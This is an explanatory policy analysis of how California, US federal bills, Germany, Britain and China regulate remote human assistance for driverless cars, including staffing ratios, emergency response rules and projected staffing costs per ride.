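Companies must get approval for an amended permit before they add a type of road, expand to a new area or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, but not before they cut the number of remote agents or stop answering a kind of question. They must report "any changes to remote assistants or remote drivers" within ten business days, but that may mean only changes of personnel. The department could close this gap by requiring an updated safety case before a company stops answering a kind of question that affects safety.

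The department can reverse a withdrawal of human oversight that goes badly. It can shrink a fleet, limit its roads or hours, or require a person in the car. It lifts the restriction when the company shows with data that it has fixed the problem. California's freeway ban on Waymo works much the same way.

### Where California requires a person

California requires some human support no matter how good the driving software is. Its deployment rules require a connection through which the car can "seek and receive remote operations support, as applicable". The words "as applicable" probably allow a car that never asks for advice. But the company must also monitor the car and the connection continuously and have people available for emergency services.

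Police, firefighters and dispatchers must be able to reach a member of the company's remote staff within 30 seconds, by phone or through a device on the car. That person has to know the car's situation and be able to stop the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

From 1 July 2028, a new law will go further. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough network capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they project could happen at once. They will also need enough staff to respond immediately to every request for remote support, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car. In the blackout illustration, this staffing rule would have required about 118 agents instead of 70. The law also requires companies to send local technicians immediately after a crash or a call from emergency services, and it lets cities sue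 over some violations.

An earlier version of the bill would have required at least one remote worker for every three cars, according to the California Legislature's analysis, whereas Waymo has one agent for every 43. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that a fixed ratio ignores how often the cars ask for help per hour, trip or mile. That is a good objection, because a company that halved its requests would still have needed as many people. The final law instead lets staffing fall as requests fall, but it relies on the company to estimate its own worst case honestly.

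The state's taxi regulator also relies on the DMV's rules. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, notes that companies in its driverless pilot programme must comply with the DMV's requirements for remote operators. The proposal would spare purpose-built robotaxis from seeking exemptions for missing windscreen wipers and mirrors, on the grounds that only human drivers need them.

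### Federal bills

US federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not the staffing of remote assistance. In a March letter asking NHTSA to investigate the practice, Markey (2026) wrote that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey was also working on a bill to regulate remote assistants.

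Markey had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January. It would make NHTSA collect the miles automated vehicles drive, their unplanned stoppages, and injuries to human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, according to a summary from Senator Markey's office (2026). Outsiders could then calculate stoppages per mile for every company. The summary doesn't mention requests for help, so the bill might not produce the figure the companies refused to give Markey. The official digest of California's SB 1246 also doesn't list those requests among the data companies will have to report.

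The Stay in Your Lane Act, which Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in December 2025, would ban self-driving technology from operating outside the conditions its developers designed it for. The bill would not help with a strange event on a street where the car is designed to drive.

### Germany, Britain and China

Germany has gone furthest in reserving some decisions for a person. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who need not watch it constantly but must be able to switch off its driving function. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree, it must reach a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. This approval is required even if the car could perform the manoeuvre perfectly without help. The car must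 also reach a minimal risk condition if it loses its connection to the supervisor.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when nobody in the car is responsible for driving, a company licensed as the operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, so the company might eventually be able to meet some of this duty with software.

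In 2023 China's transport ministry issued guidelines that let driverless taxi operators replace the safety officer in the car with a remote one, as long as there is at least one remote officer for every three cars. The draft national standard that followed the Wuhan outage would also require the car to cope when the remote officer can't help.

### How long will people be needed?

Waymo's requests per mile will probably keep falling as its software improves, but that won't soon eliminate the need for remote staff. Suppose Waymo's cars now get one answer from remote staff every 9.4 miles, and the rate halves every year for five years. The cars would then need one about every 300 miles. If the fleet also grew to four times the size it was in early 2026, remote staff would still have to answer a question every 11 seconds.

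In The News' *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, Koopman says that people will have a role in how the cars behave, and therefore in safety, "for the foreseeable future". That seems almost certain for emergency calls and stranded passengers, but less clear for driving advice, because companies could drop most common questions within a few years if their recorded decisions were good enough.

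Others argue that excessive caution leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing automated cars on the road when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. This is a strong argument for letting safe cars operate with remote agents on call. It supports removing the agents only if paying for them keeps many safer cars off the road.

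At current staffing, that is unlikely. If an agent costs $30 an hour (again an invented figure), keeping 70 on duty day and night costs about $350,000 a week, or 88 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 rides. With one agent for every three cars, the cost would be $12.60 a ride. That expense could well slow the service's growth and keep more people in cars with human drivers.
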